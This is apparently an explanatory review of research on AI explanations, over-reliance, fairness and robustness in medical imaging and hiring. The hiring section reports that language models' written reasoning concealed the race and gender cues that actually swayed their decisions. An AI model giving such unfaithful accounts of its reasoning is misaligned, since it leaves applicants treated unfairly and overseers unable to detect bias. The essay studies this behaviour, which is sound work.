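Explanations can raise a doctor's accuracy while making her over-reliance worse. Suppose the hospital's X-ray classifier gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor follows 64 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She is also right about the 10 patients whose wrong answers she overrides, so she is right about 64 + 10 = 74 in total. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so she is right about 72 + 5 = 77. Her accuracy rises by three percentage points, but her over-reliance,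 the share of wrong answers she follows, rises from 50% to 75%. She would have been right about 80 patients if she had agreed with the classifier every time.

To test whether explanations help people rely on a model only when it is right, a study has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges that it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so its participants could have improved just by accepting everything they were told.

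What people say about a model can also differ from what they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In their first experiment, people who saw the formula of a simple model reported more confidence in it than people who used a more complex model with a hidden formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the two groups' estimates were equally close to the model's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

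### Clinicians and biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith). They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

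According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points. The last number comes from McKnight's Senior Living.

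| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet they did show the fault, because for patients over 80 they highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Here, a clinician had to notice that the heat map highlighted bone, work out that the model was using age as a shortcut, and then discount the model's prediction.

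These averages also give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel out a model's benefits. If a share q of predictions is biased, the average change in accuracy with heat maps is

4.4(1 − q) − 9.1q

This reaches zero when q is about 33% with heat maps and about 20% without them. The gap between the two figures is uncertain because it depends partly on the difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, bias in a minority of cases can cancel the model's benefit in the rest.

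*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment without planted bias in which heat maps also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from the heat map was one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, which was not statistically significant.

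### Can people and a model do better together than apart?

People who can tell good advice from bad should do better with a model than either they or the model would alone. Many early experiments could not test this properly because the model was much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. When the model is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they agree blindly.

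Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Across their studies, 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. They earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after each answer whether it was right.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, they were right 88% of the time. In the other two tasks, too, people and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the answer and its confidence.

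That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly without help, and the researchers suggest that people learned to be wary after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

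Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended. This could improve their accuracy only if they found better answers themselves, and their final accuracy did not rise significantly.

#### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly

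g = (mean of the combination − mean of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the stronger of the two alone (g = −0.23), though they did better than people working without AI (g = 0.64).

Whether combining people with an AI improved accuracy depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

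Seeing an explanation made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because it partly compares studies that used different tasks, but it agrees with the randomised comparison by Bansal and colleagues.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a reason to be less pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers in the analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were correct. Among results with explanations, the average g was −0.31 without such feedback and +0.30 with it. People may need to see how often an explained answer is wrong before they can use explanations well.

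The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback and still found no benefit from explanations beyond a confidence score.

Feedback is also scarce in some of the settings where the law requires explanations. A radiologist may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a patient had pneumonia after all, and lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

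### Does seeing inside the model help?

In four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of an interpretable model that added up points for features such as floor area. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its output. Everybody saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

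People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overestimated its price because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 for all three, and did not adjust for the unusual combination. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment had the same result with prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country.

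The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates for every apartment before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the formula then no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed any clear difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not.

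A hospital could apply both measures by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the classifier's score, and by having separate software flag unusual X-rays. The researchers suggest similar steps but did not test them on anything but apartment prices, and they recruited their participants from the public online.

Transparency did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the misleading apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. Like the doctors who read through the pneumonia model and found the asthma rule, they had time to look for weaknesses in the model as a whole, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

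### When checking is easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model's advice against the risk of being wrong. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the model's answer. Explanations would therefore reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier than working alone.

Five studies with 731 people tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route. When it was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

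- In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance.
- Written directions ("left, up, right…") contained the same information but were harder to follow. They did not reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
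- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results are good evidence that effort matters, because the researchers changed the effort and the reward directly and over-reliance changed as they predicted. The main doubt is how well the results apply to decisions outside mazes. A route through a maze proves that the exit is correct, whereas a heat map only indicates which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output. A doctor who sees that the lower left lung influenced the output still has to decide whether there is pneumonia there, which is the original task.

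### Why do people accept wrong advice?

Another theory is that giving any reason makes advice more convincing, whatever the reason says. The results on beer reviews and logic questions fit this theory, since explanations there made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The maze results count against its simplest version, because written directions did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. But those directions were only lists of turns, while the logic questions came with short prose arguments, which the researchers also wrote for wrong answers. A well-written argument may still persuade people where a list of turns does not.

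This matters for language models, which can argue fluently for almost any diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence doctors. The evidence from mazes suggests that a written explanation would help most when it points to something the doctor can check in seconds, such as the location and size of a shadow on the scan. General medical reasons would take longer to check and might only make the diagnosis sound more convincing.

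Expertise protects people from a model's mistakes less than one might expect. The clinicians in Jabbour's study diagnosed patients for a living, and the biased models still misled them. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of participant type. In their analysis, it mattered whether people were better than the AI at the particular task, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer. If a hospital buys a classifier because it outperforms its doctors, those doctors may therefore be poorly placed to catch the classifier's mistakes.

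Forcing people to think harder has had mixed results. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise, measures such as making people wait before they saw an explanation reduced their reliance on both wrong and right advice, so overall performance did not improve significantly.

### When lower trust is the right result

An explanation that reveals a serious fault in a model should not increase people's trust in it, though developers often hope that explanations will. Some of the students who learned that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves rightly stopped trusting it.

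In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, charts explaining why a model had approved or refused loans. The model had learned from data in which 31% of men and 11% of women qualified, and it favoured men. After each chart, participants answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

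Across six common types of chart, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The link ran mostly through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

Apart from this route, comprehension had no clear effect on trust.

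In controlled comparisons, the researchers then added explicit numbers to a chart that had left people to work out each feature's influence. The numbers improved comprehension, led people to notice more bias and lowered their trust. Trust was higher in a different group that saw a fairer model with the same style of chart. A good explanation should work this way, lowering trust in a biased model and raising it in a fairer one.

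But the researchers also increased people's trust in the biased model without changing it, by adding graphs that made the bias less noticeable. People's comprehension scores barely changed. A company that chose its explanations by how much customers trusted the model would have picked the version with the extra graphs.

Participants also trusted the model more and perceived less bias in it when they thought it would give them a loan. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory, apparently because its charts listed sex and age among the features.

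The study measured trust by questionnaire, and lower trust does not show that people rely on the model appropriately. A loan officer who came to distrust the model altogether might start overriding its sound decisions too. If she had learned from the chart that the model scores women unfairly low, she would do better to recheck the women it refused, and perhaps the men it only just approved.

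## When does improving one goal improve the others?

Improving one goal tends to improve the others when the same shortcut is damaging all of them. A model that relies on a photograph's background or a patient's age will be wrong most often in cases where that cue and the answer don't match. If those cases mostly come from one group of people, the model is unfair to that group. If they become more common after deployment, the model's overall accuracy drops, so it also lacks robustness. If a person can see or name the cue, an explanation may reveal it, so developers know what to remove.

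### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a collection of images called Waterbirds to study such a shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appear over water, and 95% of landbirds appear on land. This makes four groups of very different sizes:

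| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

A model that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of images with this mix, but wrong about every bird in the two mismatched groups. A standard network trained in the usual way, by minimising its average loss, was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group.

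Worst-group accuracy measures robustness here as well as fairness. If group g makes up a share q of the images a model meets in use, and accuracy within each group stays the same, then

overall accuracy = Σ q(g) × acc(g) ≥ min over g of acc(g)

The model's overall accuracy cannot fall below its accuracy on the worst-performing group, whatever the mix of the four groups. Raising that group's accuracy therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for overall accuracy.

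#### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ* = argmin over θ of max over g [ average loss of model θ on training examples from group g ]

The training algorithm gives every group a weight. It keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses, so the model learns more from their examples.

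This often fails with large networks because they can memorise the whole training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst group looks as good as the rest. The researchers prevented this by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant, because networks generalise worst from small groups.

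The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, with both methods tuned. In the second task, a network distinguished blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. In the third task, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The shortcut was words such as "never", which often appeared in contradictions.

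| | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy in the worst groups rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. A simpler method, which shows the model every group equally often, did almost as well on the birds, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group. On the sentences, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

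Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must already suspect that the model relies on the background. An explanation can raise that suspicion. In the experiments with planted faults, for example, heat maps highlighted the sky and bamboo behind birds and dogs. The labels can be rough, as the researchers showed on the hair-colour task by replacing the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst-performing original group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty on large parameters.

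The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of known groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a test in which the species within the smallest Waterbirds groups also changed. The worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. A hospital equivalent would be a classifier trained to do well on older women and then used on older women with different illnesses.

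### A shortcut with no exceptions

Group DRO also needs some examples that break the pattern. If the training data had contained no waterbirds on land, Group DRO would have had no such group to give more weight to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies this harder case, where no examples break the pattern. It trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts occupation perfectly in these data, so the classifier can fit the labels equally well by detecting either one.

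Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers list the features active inside the language model behind the classifier and estimate how much each one contributes to the classifier's accuracy.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each important feature most strongly and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. The researchers switch off the features that the person judged irrelevant.
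4. They can then train the classifier a little more on the same biographies, to recover any useful ability it lost.

In this case, 67 features mattered. The researchers switched off 55 of them, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how well its outputs matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance.

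| | Occupation | Gender | Occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After step 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After step 4 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is the clearest example of explainability improving both fairness and robustness. The repaired classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although its labelled training data included no biographies of female professors or male nurses. The explanations had to be readable for this to work. When Marks and colleagues tried the same steps with individual neurons, they gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

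The test was easy in other respects. The language model was tiny, with about 70 million parameters, and anyone can recognise that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor. A person might not recognise that a subtler cue is irrelevant. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in occupation accuracy from more specialised autoencoders. But it used the balanced, labelled biographies to choose which features to remove, so this was not a second test of whether a person can pick them out unaided.

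### Fairness at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied demographic shortcuts on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or race and sex together), six training methods, 12 sets of training options and three random seeds.

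For each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from the network's internal representation of an X-ray, and used the classifier's AUC to measure how strongly the network encoded the group. They also measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the network missed disease. In networks trained in the ordinary way, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

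Networks that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in judging whether an X-ray was free of disease, 0.81 for age in detecting an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. As with CheXzero, these correlations do not prove that the networks used demographic information to make diagnoses.

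Better evidence comes from training methods designed to counter the shortcuts. Two of these were group DRO and adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the patient's group from the first network's representation while the first learns to make that impossible. (This method does not use adversarial examples.) For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a gap of 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Both methods could close this gap with a similar AUC. But when judging whether an X-ray was free of disease, fairer networks did worse on measures other than AUC. They had larger differences in calibration between groups and lower average precision, a measure of how many flagged cases are correct.

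#### Does the repair transfer?

The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping, eight had a correlation of at least 0.5 between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, three had a weaker positive correlation, and five had a negative one. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, and −0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by race and sex. In the second case, a developer who picked the network that was fairest in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair ones elsewhere.

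Yang and colleagues explain the change by splitting the new gap into parts:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (rise in group 1's error rate) − (rise in group 2's error rate)

One of their networks, trained on X-rays from Stanford, judged whether a patient was free of disease. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which gives

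0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points

A network that is fair where it was trained will therefore stay fair elsewhere only if the move affects both groups about equally. The network got worse for everyone in Boston, but it became unfair because it was less robust for women than for men. Further training to equalise the error rates at Stanford could have removed at most 0.1 points of the 3.2-point gap in Boston.

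#### Choosing a network by what it encodes

A developer normally has to choose a network before seeing the hospital where it will be used. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules that use only the Boston results to choose among networks with a good overall AUC. They judged each rule by how far the chosen network's gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap among these networks there, and averaged this excess over 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and patient grouping.

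Choosing the network whose representation revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the six training methods, adversarial training against a second network did best on average.

This result gives developers a practical reason to look inside a model, because a simple test of the networks' internal representations was a better guide to fairness at new hospitals than tests of their outputs in Boston. The advantage is an average over many settings, so a hospital would still need to compare miss rates among its own patients. The internal test also needs demographic records for the training images.

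### Changing the images instead

Developers without such records may be able to weaken demographic shortcuts by changing the training images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training, which made networks less accurate at identifying a patient's race, age or sex. In networks trained on these images to detect disease, differences in error rates remained but shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. In brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the differences shrank by 53% between age groups and 31% between the sexes.

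In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on real X-rays, used it to produce artificial ones for each diagnosis, and added these to a classifier's training data. On X-rays from a different source, the classifier's average AUC was 5.2% higher than that of a classifier trained without the artificial images, and the gap between the sexes was 44.6% smaller.

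The gains were larger on the new source than on the original one, as would be expected if the artificial images weakened cues specific to the original collection. But making training images more varied does not always improve both fairness and accuracy. On skin photographs, Ktena and colleagues found that a combination of standard image alterations made a classifier more accurate but less fair. Developers who use either method therefore need to measure fairness and accuracy separately.

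### Hiring with language models

A model that treats job applicants fairly in a test can also treat the same applicants unfairly in real use when only the instructions change. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They used pairs of applications that differed only in names or other signs of race and gender, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

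With simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the models treated the pairs almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture made little difference.

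Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict, so an employer that had tested one version would know little about the racial gaps in the next. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers searched it for keywords and had another language model review it, but found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned that signal.

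#### Editing the internal directions

Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal activity of four open models. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors.

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the vectors for each group.
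2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move each of its vectors v to that midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if texts about men average 5 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1, the edit sets every vector to 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the two groups of texts apart. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer.

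The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had found the directions using separate, artificial texts. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Morehouse College's, most of whose students are Black. Deleting names would not have removed that clue.

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the four models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit that set the demographic component to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, so the researchers used the midpoint instead.

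The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot use it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description.

#### Later tests

Studies from 2026 support parts of the diagnosis. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for influences that a model does not mention. A language model suggests attributes that might matter. The system then adds or removes each one in many applications and records whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning cites the attribute. Using Karvonen and Marks's résumés with seven models, they found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black applicants, that the models' reasoning did not acknowledge. The search also found influences nobody had listed beforehand,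 such as one model's preference for Spanish-speaking applicants.

But Arcuschin and colleagues also found many cases that their search excluded because the model's reasoning cited race or gender too often. They counted an attribute as cited even if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. The complete omission that Karvonen and Marks observed is therefore not a general rule, although reading the reasoning would still not reveal some of the gaps.

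Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. All the later models either had no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by at most 3.0 points. The largest gender gap was 5.8 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear racial or gender gap.

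That is encouraging, but the prompts asked for a one-word answer and didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. Karvonen and Marks's models also looked nearly unbiased under simple conditions, so this result cannot show how GPT-5.4-mini would behave with a real employer's prompt. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advertisement can also trigger bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models assessing Japanese résumés favoured women even when told to ignore name and gender.

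The repair has been tested less than the diagnosis. Arcuschin et al. and Gao et al. looked only at the models' outputs and did not try the internal edit. The main evidence for the edit is still the original experiment, which used four open models that newer ones have since overtaken.

### When does removing group information hurt?

Group information sometimes helps a model reach the right answer, and removing it then makes the model worse. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove a general version of this for methods that remove all group information from a model's representation. They call such a method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. They call it harmless if the new representation still contains everything in the image that helps to predict the label in use. Their proof, in outline, runs like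 this:

1. Ordinary training, with enough data, keeps group information only if it helps to predict the training labels.
2. An effective method therefore discards something that was useful in training.
3. If the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, the discarded information would have been useful there too, so the method is not harmless.

A method can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the data change between training and use. Removing group information relies on the link between group and label disappearing. The proof does not establish how large the loss will be if the link remains. In Yang and colleagues' tests in Boston, the AUC barely changed, while calibration and precision worsened more.

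#### Why the cause of the link matters

Whether the link should disappear depends on what caused it. Jones and Glocker describe three medical cases:

- Patients in one region have their ultrasound scans later in the course of a disease, so the same disease looks different in their images.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
- Software extracts diagnoses from written reports and makes more mistakes with reports in one language.

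In the third case, the link comes from errors in the labels, so a model should not reproduce it. The second case is harder because the difference in disease is real. A model that ignores it may be less accurate at a hospital where access is still unequal, but may do better at one where access is equal. Developers cannot tell from the training data alone which case applies, because different causes can produce the same data. They have to find out how the hospital collected its images and labels, and then decide which links a model may use.

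Some links between a patient's traits and disease are plainly medical. In Yang and colleagues' example, a model for breast cancer should rely on sex to the extent that sex affects the risk. Hiring is simpler in this respect, because employers generally may not prefer applicants of one race or sex, even if that trait predicted performance.

#### How easily can a model tell the groups apart?

The benefit also depends on how much the images reveal about a patient's group. In Jones and Glocker's tests, a network identified sex with an AUC of 0.99 from Boston chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from one collection of retina photographs. They trained networks on deliberately biased data and tested them on unbiased data. When groups were easy to tell apart, removing group information made the networks more accurate for the disadvantaged group without harming the other, but when groups were hard to tell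 apart, it made the networks substantially less accurate for both.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. In collections where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, this caused no significant loss of accuracy. A network that cannot separate the groups must use one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in the other group largely made up for the wrong ones. Such a network holds little group information, so trying to remove it probably destroys useful medical information.

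Adding more data from a neglected group also helps that group in some cases but not others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models on a fixed amount of data, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of this extra data. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the extra data left that source out.

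The usual reasons for rebalancing, that a group was rare in the earlier training data or that the model performed badly on it, did not predict which groups would benefit. Some of these groups gained nothing from a larger share of the data. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. Before paying for more X-rays of women, the developer of the hospital's classifier could therefore check whether the model separates women from men internally. If it doesn't, more X-rays of men may improve its accuracy for women as much as more X-rays of women would.

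## When do the goals conflict?

Some conflicts are mathematically unavoidable, whatever the training method. Others are side effects of current methods, which experiments can measure and better methods may reduce. The strongest proofs concern conflicts within fairness itself, where satisfying one measure can make it impossible to satisfy another.

### Measures of fairness that exclude each other

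Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied software that predicts reoffending, but the argument applies to any yes-or-no prediction. For the hospital's pneumonia classifier, it links the false-negative rate (FNR) and false-positive rate (FPR) within one group of patients to two other quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who have pneumonia.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have it.

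A group of n patients contains np ill ones, of whom the classifier catches np(1 − FNR). For every ill patient it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV well ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the n(1 − p) well patients gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients with different base rates of illness. It wants a flag to be equally reliable in both groups (a PPV of 0.8) and to miss the same share of ill patients in each (an FNR of 0.2).

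| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Well | 500 | 800 |
| Well and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy patient in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. To equalise the false-positive rates too, the hospital would have to give up one of the other two equalities. When base rates differ, only a classifier that raises no false alarms can satisfy all three.

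This explains a dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending software whose secrecy American courts accepted. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both were correct. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR had both been equal, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been higher by a factor of

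(0.51/0.49) / (0.39/0.61) ≈ 1.6

COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which by the same formula widens the gap further.

The harm from unequal false-positive rates depends on what a flag leads to. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, false-positive rates of 20% and 5% mean that people who would not reoffend serve (0.20 − 0.05) × 12 = 1.8 months longer, on average, in one group than in the other. In the hospital, a false alarm only leads to a second look, so unequal false-positive rates may be the easiest inequality to accept.

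Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for well people in both. Call these averages s₁ for the ill and s₀ for the well. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

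p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

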